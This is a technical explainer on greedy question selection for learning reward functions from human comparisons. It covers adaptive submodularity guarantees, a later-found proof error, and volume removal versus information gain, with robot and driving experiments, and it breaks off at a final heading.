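# Why greedy selection guarantees break for learning rewards from human comparisons

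## Greedy question selection and the theorem behind it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their choices and judgements, instead of pursuing a goal a programmer wrote. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons, in which the system shows someone two robot movements or two chatbot answers and asks which is better. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and people will answer only a limited number of questions, so the choice of the next question matters a good deal.

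In principle, the system should choose each question by considering all the questions that might follow it, but this is rarely feasible. A full plan for 20 two-way questions has to specify what to ask after each of about a million answer histories. Practical systems instead choose greedily, picking the question with the largest expected immediate gain. For one class of idealised problems, Golovin and Krause proved in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) that greedy choice is not much worse than the best possible plan. Researchers disagree about how much of that result holds when the questions concern a real person's preferences.

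### Comparisons and reward weights

Take a robot that carries a tray through a room full of people. Each route it could take has measurable features, such as its speed and the distance it keeps from bystanders. Write Φ(A) for the list of feature values of route A. The usual assumption is that the person scores a route by a weighted sum of its features:

reward of A = w·Φ(A) = w₁Φ₁(A) + w₂Φ₂(A) + …

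The robot does not know the reward weights w. It starts with a prior, which is a probability p(w) for each candidate w, and then asks preference queries: here are routes A and B, which do you prefer? Each answer changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × p(w) / Σ P(answer | w′) × p(w′)

where the sum runs over all candidates w′.

To use the rule, the robot needs P(answer | w), a model of how someone with weights w would answer. One option is to assume that people always pick the route with the higher reward. A more forgiving and very common option is the Boltzmann choice model, under which people mostly pick the better route but slip more often when the two are close:

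P(A | w) = exp(β w·Φ(A)) / [exp(β w·Φ(A)) + exp(β w·Φ(B))]

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the errors disappear.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 2), route A has features (3, 1) and route B has features (2, 2). Then A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. The person picks B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, when β = 1, and with probability 0.95 when β = 3. Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to (1, 2) and 0.5 to (2, 1), under which A would be worth 7 and B would be worth 6. If β = 1 and the person picks B, the probability of (1, 2) rises to 0.73. If the robot instead assumed error-free answers, that probability would rise to 1, and no later answer could make the robot consider (2, 1) again.

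### Diminishing returns from questions

Golovin and Krause work with items whose states are hidden until someone selects them. For preference queries, an item is a question and its state is the answer. Let ψ stand for the questions asked so far together with their answers, and let f(ψ) measure how much they have achieved. The expected gain from a further question q is

Δ(q | ψ) = E[ f(ψ and the answer to q) − f(ψ) | ψ ]

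Greedy selection means asking the question with the largest Δ(q | ψ), or the largest Δ(q | ψ) per unit of cost if some questions are dearer than others. The theory rests on two properties of f:

- *Adaptive monotonicity*: Δ(q | ψ) ≥ 0 for every question and every possible history. No question does harm in expectation.
- *Adaptive submodularity*: Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever ψ′ consists of ψ plus further answers. A question's expected gain never rises as answers come in.

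Adaptive submodularity is demanding because it must hold for every possible sequence of answers, not just on average. It also depends on the prior, so the same f can be adaptive submodular under one prior but not another. Golovin and Krause give a simple case where it fails. All items share the same state, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and f counts the 1s. The first item has an expected gain of 1/2. If it turns out to be a 1, the gain from each remaining item rises to 1, double what it was before the first answer.

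The property does hold for a natural measure of progress in identification problems, where the aim is to find the one true hypothesis among finitely many and each answer eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with it. Let f be the total prior probability of the eliminated hypotheses. Suppose that, among the hypotheses still standing, those with prior mass a would answer "A" and those with mass b would answer "B". The chance of "A" is a/(a + b), and that answer removes mass b; the chance of "B" is b/(a + b), and that answer removes mass a. The expected gain is therefore 2ab/(a + b). This expression never goes up when a or b goes down, and further answers can only shrink a and b, so the gain from the question can only fall. (Volume removal, a selection rule for preference queries, extends this measure to noisy answers; information gain counts the expected drop in uncertainty in bits instead.)

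### The two guarantees

One guarantee applies when the number of questions is fixed in advance. Let F(greedy, l) be the expected value of f after l greedy questions, and F(best, k) the expected value under the best adaptive plan with k questions. If f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, then

F(greedy, l) ≥ (1 − exp(−l/k)) × F(best, k)

Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best plan achieves with the same number of questions. If greedy selection can ask twice as many questions as the best plan, it achieves at least 86 per cent.

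Suppose greedy selection has reached an average value F, and the best k-question plan would reach F\*. If that plan were run after the questions already asked, the total would be at least F\* by monotonicity, so its k questions would together add at least F\* − F. By adaptive submodularity, none of them adds more in expectation than the best single question now available, which is the one greedy selection picks. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after l questions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ˡ F\*, which is less than exp(−l/k) F\*. With l = k, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of F\*. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, even when all the answers are known beforehand.

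The other guarantee concerns cost. Here the questioning goes on until only one hypothesis is left, and the issue is how many questions that takes. For error-free answers, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives this as the strongest bound then known:

expected cost of greedy ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected cost of the best plan

where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. With equal priors over m hypotheses the factor is ln m + 1.

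### Eight candidates, three questions

Suppose each of the tray-carrying robot's routes has three features: speed, distance from people, and tray height. The person wants either more or less of each, so every weight is +1 or −1 and there are eight candidates for w, each with prior 1/8. The person always answers correctly. For each feature, the robot can show two routes that differ only in that feature, and the answer reveals the sign of that feature's weight.

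The first question leaves four candidates, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. The expected gains are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8, the prior mass of the seven wrong candidates. Greedy selection is optimal here because separating m equally likely hypotheses with two-way questions takes at least log₂ m questions on average, which is three for eight candidates. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) uses this bound to judge greedy selection.

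Greedy selection stops being optimal if the list has one more question. Suppose the robot can also ask the person to compare a route that is high in all three features with one that is low in all three. The person prefers the high route if at least two of the weights are +1, which is true of four of the eight candidates. This question also rules out half the candidates, so its expected gain is also 1/2, and greedy will ask it first if it takes very slightly less effort than the others. Each single-feature question then splits the four surviving candidates three to one, and the expected number of questions rises from 3 to 3.25. With a budget of two questions, greedy removes 11/16 of the prior mass on average, which is 92 per cent of the 12/16 that the best plan removes.

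The fixed-budget guarantee of 63 per cent held but was rather pessimistic. The cost guarantee allows a factor of ln 8 + 1, about 3.1, which comes to more than nine questions and is no constraint when the list has only four. Logarithmic factors like this are informative only when the list is long, and even then greedy tends to do far better than they require. Al-Thani and colleagues ran greedy selection on a database of toxins and their symptoms, where the task is to identify a toxin by asking about symptoms. On five versions of the data, each with about 400 distinct toxins, greedy needed around 8.7 questions on average and came within 0.03 per cent of a lower bound on what any plan could achieve. With only 15 randomly chosen symptoms to ask about, it was still within 4 per cent. For 405 toxins, their own theorem guarantees only that greedy stays within 28 times the optimum.

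### An error in the proof, and what stands now

The factor ln(1/p_min) + 1 came from a more general claim by Golovin and Krause. Suppose f has a maximum value Q that the system can always reach by asking enough questions, and let η be the smallest gap between Q and any lower value f can take. They claimed that the expected number of questions greedy selection needs to reach Q is at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times the optimum. Identification is the case where Q = 1 and η = p_min.

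In 2017 Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama found an error in the proof. Golovin and Krause then posted a new version that had a weaker factor, (ln(Q/η) + 1)², and required stronger forms of monotonicity and submodularity. The error also affected other work that had relied on the original claim. In *Revisiting the Approximation Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2018) repaired part of the damage by proving single-logarithm bounds of a slightly different form, but only for items whose states are independent. Answers to preference queries are not independent, since they all depend on the same w.

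Part of the difficulty is that capping f at the goal value can destroy adaptive submodularity, as Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni pointed out in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019). For ordinary submodular functions, one can cap f this way and reuse the argument for a fixed budget. Esfandiari and colleagues proved a single-logarithm bound by a different method, but it includes a factor that also grows with the number of questions on the list. Al-Thani and colleagues removed that dependence and got 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), for a slightly narrower class of functions in which f depends only on the answers already seen.

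The squared factor does not hold either. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample with four items, where the goal is to observe one success. Four hidden coins decide the outcomes. Item a succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 comes up heads, b if coin 3 or coin 4 does, and c if coin 1 or coin 3 does. Item d always succeeds but costs more. At the start, a, b and c look equally good. The best plan tries a, then b, then d. A greedy system may start with c, and if c fails, a and b become less likely to succeed because each now depends on one coin instead of two. This is much the same mistake as the robot's all-three-features question.

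With the right odds on the coins, greedy's cost is at least 1.15 times the optimum, and a computer search found a similar case with a ratio of 1.3. Even these small gaps rule out both the original claim and its replacement. In these examples Q = 1, so ln Q + 1 and its square both equal 1, and under either bound greedy would have to be exactly optimal. The counterexample uses items of unequal cost, so it does not by itself settle the case where every question costs the same.

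The guarantees for identification are better than this history suggests, because several proofs never relied on the general claim. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists the proved factors. The list does not include ln(1/p_min) + 1 for unequal priors, but for equal priors and two-way questions it includes a factor of ln m, which is slightly better than the original claim. This factor applies to the familiar greedy rule of removing as much prior mass as possible. In the eight-candidate case, it lowers the bound from about nine questions to about six. The paper also adds its own bound for a greedy rule that counts eliminated hypotheses instead of weighting them by prior probability. The factor in that bound does not become very large when some hypothesis is very improbable.

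| Problem | Proved factor for greedy selection | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget, l greedy questions against the best k | at least 1 − exp(−l/k) of the best value | Golovin and Krause |
| Reaching a goal value Q | cost at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times optimal | Al-Thani and colleagues |
| Identification, equal priors, two-way questions | cost at most ln m times optimal | listed by Zhuo and Nagarajan |
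| Identification, any priors, equal costs | cost at most 2 ln(1/p_min) times optimal | listed by Zhuo and Nagarajan |
| Identification, any priors and costs, counting hypotheses | cost at most 8(1 + ln m) times optimal | Zhuo and Nagarajan |

*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) still gives 4(1 + ln Q) as the general bound for whole-number f, where η can be 1. Better analysis is unlikely to remove the logarithm, because when priors are unequal, it is NP-hard to find a plan within a factor smaller than ln m of optimal.

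None of this affected the fixed-budget guarantee. The error was in the argument about cost, and Golovin and Krause kept the 1 − 1/e theorem unchanged in their corrected version. Esfandiari and colleagues, writing after the error was found, treat the theorem as established and tight.

### What the guarantees assume

The identification guarantee holds only for finitely many hypotheses. Its approximation factor depends on either the number of hypotheses or the smallest prior probability among them, and in both versions the factor grows without limit as the list of candidate weights gets finer.

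It also requires answers that rule out hypotheses. Under the Boltzmann model with a finite β, every answer has nonzero probability under every w, so no hypothesis is ever eliminated and the list never shrinks to one. The fixed-budget guarantee applies to any f with the two properties, with or without noise, but the proof above that removed mass has those properties assumes that answers eliminate hypotheses.

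The list of questions has to be finite, and the system has to search it for the best one, though a weaker guarantee still holds if the search is approximate. If the system always finds a question with at least 1/α of the best available gain, the fixed-budget bound becomes 1 − exp(−l/(αk)). With equal budgets (l = k) and α = 2, the guarantee drops from 63 to 39 per cent.

The system's model of the person has to be correct, both in its prior over w and in its account of how w turns into answers. Golovin and Krause allow some error here too. If each full set of answers has a believed probability between c and d times the true one, greedy selection behaves like an approximate search with α = d/c. Beliefs that are off by up to a factor of two in either direction give α = 4 and a guarantee of 22 per cent. If the model assigns probability zero to the way the person actually answers, no such c exists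 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Lastly, the person must not change during the questioning. In the formal set-up, every question has a fixed answer before anyone asks it, and asking changes only what the system knows. Golovin and Krause note that their framework does not directly cover cases where selecting an item alters the hidden state. Two such cases are a person who changes their mind because of the options they have just seen and a person who answers the fortieth question more carelessly than the first.

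## The view that the guarantee carries over

Two of these assumptions fail when a robot learns real-valued reward weights from a fallible person. There are infinitely many candidates for w, and no answer ever rules one out. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, nevertheless gave a bound for this setting. Instead of eliminated hypotheses, their greedy selection counts lost belief mass, which they call volume. This step is mathematically sound. It is less clear whether the bound has much to do with learning, and that depends on the formula the robot uses to score an answer.

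### Volume removal

Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full. Her example is a car that learns how someone would like to be driven. For each question, the person sees two short drives through the same scenario, with the same starting positions and the same movements by another car, and says which is better. The reward is w·Φ as before, and the prior is uniform over the unit ball, the set of all w of length at most 1.

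After each answer, the robot multiplies its belief at every w by P(answer | w), as Bayes' rule requires, but skips the division that would bring the total back to 1, so the total shrinks as answers come in. Volume removal means choosing the question that is expected to shrink the total the most.

Write m(w) for the unnormalised belief so far. The two possible answers to a question would leave the masses

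M1 = ∫ m(w) P(A | w) dw  and  M2 = ∫ m(w) P(B | w) dw

For every w the two answer probabilities add up to 1, so M1 + M2 is the mass the robot has now. The calculation for eliminated hypotheses then carries over, with M1 and M2 in place of a and b:

expected removal = 2·M1·M2 / (M1 + M2)

Any further answer multiplies m(w) by a number between 0 and 1 at every w, so M1 and M2 cannot grow. The formula's derivative with respect to M1 is 2·M2²/(M1 + M2)², which is never negative, and the derivative with respect to M2 is never negative either. The expected removal from a question therefore cannot increase as answers accumulate, which is adaptive submodularity. Adaptive monotonicity also holds because no answer adds mass.

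The argument also holds for continuous weights and noisy choices. Continuous weights turn a sum into an integral, and noisy choices turn factors of 0 and 1 into factors in between, so an answer need not eliminate any hypothesis. The only assumption about the person is that each answer depends only on w and the question, in the way the model specifies.

The fixed-budget guarantee then applies directly. In Sadigh's version, greedy selection removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 90 per cent as much, it needs 2.3 times as many questions. The error in Golovin and Krause's cost proof does not affect this result.

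Sadigh's robot maximises the smaller of the two possible removals, rather than the expected removal, as a precaution against an unhelpful answer. Under the Boltzmann model, both criteria choose the same query. If p is the probability of answer A, the smaller removal is proportional to min(p, 1 − p) and the expected removal to 2p(1 − p), and both rise as p approaches 1/2.

The theorem assumes that people answer according to the Boltzmann model. It doesn't account for the error from representing the robot's belief with a finite sample of weights, or for the chance that the search over trajectories may miss the best question. Sadigh acknowledges that one cannot generally make strict claims about convergence. Even a perfect search might make little progress if the feasible trajectories are all very similar.

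Volume also overstates progress. Suppose the best plan halves the remaining mass with each of ten questions, leaving 1 part in 1,024. Ten greedy questions are guaranteed to remove at least 63 per cent as much, which could leave about 377 parts in 1,024. Two halvings would leave only 256, so a robot could ask two good questions and eight worthless ones and still satisfy the guarantee. Greedy selection needs 69 questions before the theorem guarantees that only about 2 parts in 1,024 remain.

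### The driving experiments

The experiments were a better reason to use the method than the theorem was. Sadigh simulated a person who always picked the drive with the higher reward, based on hidden true weights on five features: distance from the road's edge, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding the other car. Sadigh measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the robot's sampled weights and the true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the robot has the direction of the true weights exactly right.

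One baseline picked a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief and showed the best drive for each. This is a fairer comparison than two random drives would be. The other baseline chose its questions by volume removal, but from a fixed sample instead of constructing new trajectories.

Volume removal with newly constructed trajectories beat both baselines. In paired t-tests with 1,999 degrees of freedom, t was 122.4 against the first baseline and 35.4 against the second. The average leads were about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, so choosing the question actively mattered much more than constructing it from scratch. After 200 questions, the belief had settled close to the true weights.

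Sadigh also tried a version in which the robot could pick any difference in features without finding two drives that produce it. Actively choosing questions still helped, but constructing new ones no longer beat choosing from a fixed sample. The difference is only five numbers, which a sample can easily cover, and a search through a list cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

These comparisons support choosing questions actively, but they do not test the theorem. The theorem compares greedy selection with the best adaptive plan, which nobody can compute for a problem of this size.

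Sadigh then tried the method on real people. The robot started from a reference belief about driving and asked each person 10 questions. They then rated the driving produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered version on a seven-point scale. People tended to prefer the learned weights, but most ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. It is hard to know how much the ten answers added to the starting belief.

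### Asking ten questions at a time

The method was also slow. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that it took an average of 79.2 seconds to produce one driving question, so a session of 150 questions would mean more than three hours of waiting. They proposed choosing b questions at once and updating the belief only after the person had answered them all. With b = 10, the time per question fell to about 5.5 seconds, or 14 minutes for the session.

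The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-copies, so most of their methods accept somewhat lower scores to get more variety. In successive elimination, the robot takes the 200 highest-scoring questions, finds the two most similar, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

Their theorem covers successive elimination and simply choosing the top b questions. Given b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, either method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. The best question is always in the batch, because the robot drops a question only in favour of a higher-scoring one. The proof applies Sadigh's theorem to that question and treats the other b − 1 as if they removed nothing.

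This is a very pessimistic way to count. With batches of ten and the same number of questions as the best plan, the guarantee drops from 63 per cent to under 10. Bıyık and Sadigh also set aside three sources of error:

- The robot searches a finite sample of trajectories.
- It replaces the Boltzmann probabilities with a simpler formula.
- It estimates its belief from sampled weights, and its optimiser may not find the best question.

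In practice the batches did far better than the factor of b suggests. On an artificial linear system with noisy answers, one-at-a-time selection learned fastest, random questions were slowest and all the batch methods fell in between. But one-at-a-time selection did poorly on two other simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser was getting stuck. If so, optimiser error, which is not covered by the theorem, did more harm than batching, despite the theorem's tenfold penalty for batching.

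Their user study is also better evidence of personalisation than the earlier one. Ten people answered 150 questions for each of two tasks. Driving was safe and sensible after about 70 answers, and the ball-tossing weights had mostly settled after about 100. People again had similar driving preferences, but they preferred different baskets in the tossing task, and the learned weights reflected this.

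### Two copies of the same route

Sadigh also co-authored the main objection to volume removal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question whose options are all identical achieves the largest possible expected removal.

Suppose a question has K options and the robot predicts that the person will choose them with probabilities p₁, …, p_K. If the person picks option i, a fraction 1 − pᵢ of the mass disappears. The expected fraction removed is therefore 1 − Σ pᵢ², which can be at most 1 − 1/K, and it reaches that limit when all the pᵢ are equal. Identical options make them equal under any belief, because a Boltzmann chooser has nothing to go on. (The printed proof squares each candidate's choice probability before averaging over candidates, although the objective requires averaging first. The theorem survives the correction.)

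If the tray-carrying robot shows the person two copies of route A, the person picks the left-hand one with probability 1/2, whatever w is. Either answer halves the belief at every w, which removes half the volume. Ten such questions remove 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ of it, or about 99.9 per cent. But the robot learns nothing from them, because every candidate loses the same share and the belief, once normalised, is exactly the prior.

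No plan of ten two-way questions can remove more than this in expectation, since no single question can remove more than half of what is left. The theorem therefore holds, although for a quantity nobody wants. Greedy selection does exactly as well as the best plan here, which is better than the 63 per cent the theorem guarantees.

In the eight-candidate problem, three questions about the signs of the weights removed 7/8 of the prior mass and identified the person's weights. Under the Boltzmann model, three questions about identical routes also remove 7/8. Error-free answers remove mass only from wrong candidates, but under the Boltzmann model the true weights lose mass too, and that loss counts toward the volume removal objective.

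Exact copies are only the extreme case. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which hardly anyone could answer reliably. More generally, any question with a predicted 50–50 split gets the top score, whether half the candidates firmly favour each option or every candidate rates the two equally.

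The 2021 version of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which Sadigh also co-authored, acknowledges that the theorem "does not say much about the learning performance" because the volume belongs to an unnormalised distribution. The paper proposes to fix this by choosing questions by information gain, which is zero for identical options.

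### Which formula the robot used

The objection assumes that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1 for every w. Sadigh's theorem assumes this too, but her algorithm does not use such probabilities.

Let d = w·Φ(A) − w·Φ(B) be the difference in reward between the two options according to w. With β = 1, the Boltzmann probability of answer A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The dissertation uses this formula to define the method and prove the theorem. To make sampling faster, it then switches to a truncated form:

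factor after answer A = min(1, exp(d))  
factor after answer B = min(1, exp(−d))

Candidates that agree with the answer keep all their mass, and those that disagree keep a fraction exp(−|d|) of theirs. If the options are identical, d = 0 and both factors are 1 for every w, so no mass is removed and the question gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest.

Take the earlier example with two equally likely candidates, (1, 2) and (2, 1), which favour opposite routes by one unit of reward each.

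| Question | Volume removed, Boltzmann | Volume removed, truncated | Probability of the favoured candidate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A or route B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Route A or route A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 (no candidate favoured) |

Here the truncated version can separate a useful question from a useless one, but the Boltzmann version cannot. The same happens with the first question in the driving task. The uniform prior over the unit ball is symmetric, so each w that favours one drive has an opposite w that favours the other just as strongly. Under the Boltzmann model, every possible first question therefore has an expected removal of exactly 1/2, so volume removal gives no basis for choosing among them. Under the truncated model, the score is half the average of 1 − exp(−|d|), which is larger for drives that differ more.

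The 2017 system probably chose its questions this way. The dissertation uses the same symbol for the function in the selection objective and in the belief update, and its algorithm sets that function to the truncated form. Bıyık and Sadigh made the same substitution in 2018, one of the three errors that their theorem sets aside.

This may also explain why volume removal did well in the early experiments. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues instead attributed the method's success to its non-convex optimisation problem, in which the optimiser gets stuck at a reasonable question before it can find the useless one that scores best. That could be true of a robot that searches a continuous space of trajectories. But if the robot scored questions with the truncated form, there was no useless optimum to avoid.

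Sadigh's theorem does not cover the truncated form, whose two factors add up to more than 1 and so are not probabilities. But a similar guarantee holds for a robot that maximises the smaller of the two possible removals. Let V be the volume that the best k-question plan is certain to remove, whatever the person answers. If the robot ran that plan next at any stage, and the person always gave the answer that would currently remove less, the total removed would be at least V. Each of the plan's k answers would add at most what the next greedy question is certain to remove, because the removal from any given answer only falls as mass disappears. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap to V, and after k questions greedy selection has removed at least 63 per cent of V.

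So the strongest version of the case for Sadigh and colleagues uses a different formula from the one in their theorem, and a worst-case guarantee instead of an average one. The volume in this version is also more useful, because only candidates that disagree with an answer lose weight, but it still doesn't measure how accurate the belief is. The truncated factor equals the Boltzmann probability multiplied by 1 + exp(−|d|), a number between 1 and 2 that is largest when the options are nearly tied. With each answer, the robot can therefore give candidates that are indifferent between the options up to twice the relative weight they should have, and these distortions multiply across questions.

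The group itself now chooses questions by information gain instead of volume removal. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, cite the failure cases from 2019 and information gain's consistently better results. They still use the truncated form to sample weights faster.

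## The view that greedy information gain needs no such guarantee

Information gain avoids a serious flaw in volume removal but has no theorem comparable to the one behind volume removal, and most people who use it don't seem to mind. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) calls it an effective approach "despite its lack of theoretical guarantees", and points out that volume removal has the required mathematical property but performs far worse. By the time of *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024), information gain was the state-of-the-art method that new methods had to beat.

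The case for this view is mostly experimental. Greedy information gain is provably optimal in one setting, but that setting leaves out the feature of human answers that first made information gain attractive.

### What an answer is worth in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has 0.29. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the robot's belief about w now, minus its expected entropy after the answer. The same number comes out of a calculation about the answer instead of the weights:

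information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The term subtracted from it is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the choice would be even to someone who knew w exactly. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Take again the two equally likely candidates (1, 2) and (2, 1), which favour opposite routes by one unit of reward.

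| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A or route B, β = 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Route A or route B, β = 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Route A or route A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bıyık and colleagues make the point in their 2019 paper with two questions. The first is a toss-up whatever the person's weights. In the second, people with one half of the candidate weights would almost always pick the left option, and people with the other half would almost always pick the right. Volume removal scores the two questions equally. Information gain gives the first zero, the lowest possible score, and gives the second a score close to the 1-bit maximum for a two-way question. Two identical options are always a toss-up, so a robot that maximises information gain will not show them if it has a more informative question to ask.

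The same reasoning deals with near-ties. In the plate-reaching example, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second and a choice between 2 and 8 both split the range of ideal speeds at 5, but most people could answer the second. Information gain needs no added bonus to favour such easy questions, because their answers carry more information. It is also no harder to compute than volume removal. But the choice model determines which questions count as easy, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model.

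### The simulations and the Fetch study

The 2019 experiments used four simulated tasks: an artificial linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching among obstacles with a Fetch robot's arm. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated people who answered according to the Boltzmann model. Both methods picked from the same list of 500,000 random two-way questions. Bıyık and colleagues scored them by the cosine between learned and true weights, as Sadigh had done.

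Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. Letting people answer "about equal" helped volume removal considerably, because identical options no longer get the top score, but information gain was still faster. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than on random questions.

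The group repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with a continuous search over trajectories, where an optimiser can get stuck before it reaches volume removal's useless questions. Information gain again did better than volume removal. The 2019 paper defines volume removal with true Boltzmann probabilities, so neither experiment seems to show how information gain compares with the truncated formula in Sadigh's algorithm.

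The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for the task with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. Each then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, shuffled so that they could not tell which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

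- People found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- They reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, significantly so for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not for the Fetch robot.
- For driving and tossing, they also compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The Fetch robot was left out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

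This is decent evidence that volume removal selects bad questions for real people, but weaker evidence for information gain itself, because no participant answered randomly chosen questions for comparison.

Myers and colleagues did include random questions, in a harder problem where the answers come from a mixture of two people with different weights and each answer ranks six trajectories. In a simulated lunar landing task, information gain needed about 35 per cent less data than random questions and 60 per cent less than volume removal, which did worse than random. On trajectories recorded from a Fetch robot, it needed about 25 per cent less than either. They then tested only information gain and random questions on people. Information gain needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings in the landing task but only about 10 per cent fewer in the robot task, where there was less to learn.

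The 2021 journal version by Bıyık and colleagues adds experiments in which the person first demonstrates the task and then answers questions. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot as much as questions alone did with 30 questions for driving, 35 for lunar landing and 20 for Fetch. In a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, participants preferred a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 questions to one trained on five demonstrations. However, they did not find the first robot easier to train, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. These experiments chose questions by volume removal, so they support asking questions in general more than any particular way of choosing them.

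### A guarantee claimed and withdrawn

The 2019 paper did claim a guarantee, with the same form as Sadigh's but for information instead of volume. It assumed a finite list of questions and no sampling errors. The proof is short because information gain (mutual information) is submodular, and Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher had proved in 1978 that greedy selection works well for submodular functions.

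Bıyık and colleagues dropped this theorem in the journal version, where they write that information gain provides no theoretical guarantees because it is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular".

To see what the missing word does, let F(S) be the information the robot expects from a list of questions S that it writes down before hearing any answers. Adding a question q to the list contributes

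H(answer to q | answers to S) − H(answer to q | w)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on S, because once w is known, the other answers don't help predict the next one. The remaining term can only fall as S grows, because more answers make the next one easier to predict on average. So F has diminishing returns. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) states that this requires the answers to be independent of one another given the thing to be learned.

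The argument holds only on average over the possible answers. A particular answer can leave the robot less sure how the next question will be answered, which makes that question more valuable. Adaptive submodularity rules this out, and Golovin and Krause's theorem needs that condition because a robot that adapts to answers chooses each question after a particular sequence of them.

The 1978 theorem covers a robot that fixes its whole list of questions in advance, and it compares that robot only with the best fixed list. Even the best fixed list can reveal much less than questions chosen in response to earlier answers. Suppose a person's ideal speed is one of 16 equally likely values, and comparing two speeds reveals without error whether the ideal is above or below their midpoint. A robot that reacts to answers can halve the range each time and find the ideal in four questions, gaining 4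 bits of information. Four questions fixed in advance can only divide the range into five intervals, so they yield at most 2.3 bits. The theorem guarantees that a greedy list yields at least 63 per cent of the best fixed list's information, or about 1.5 bits.

Greedy selection can do well without the guarantee. In this example, it gets the full 4 bits if it can use earlier answers to choose each question. When the person answers without error, the two-way question with the largest information gain is the one that splits the belief most evenly. A rule that greedily eliminates hypotheses picks the same question. Information gain therefore shares that rule's guarantee, which is that it needs at most ln m + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy for m equally likely hypotheses, even though it lacks the property that Golovin and Krause's general theory requires.

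In the eight-candidate problem, all four questions are worth exactly 1 bit at the start, but a robot that begins with the all-three-features question gets an average of 2.5 bits from three questions, compared with 3 under the best plan. That loss is modest, but Myers and colleagues note that in pathological cases greedy information gain can fall short of the best plan by much more than a constant factor. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection is near-optimal for some problems with persistent noise, with a bound that depends on how well separated the noisy answers are. It also identifies cases where the separation is too small and greedy selection can fail to pick informative tests at all.

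The journal version still relies on greedy selection more than it should. Bıyık and colleagues claim to prove that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. They argue that questions chosen with the demonstrations in hand must be at least as informative as questions chosen without them. This is true of a single question. For a series, it requires the greedily chosen questions to be jointly at least as informative as the series chosen without the demonstrations, and greedy selection doesn't ensure that, as the all-three-features question shows. (The proof of their stopping rule has a similar gap.) In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

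### When greedy choice is the best plan

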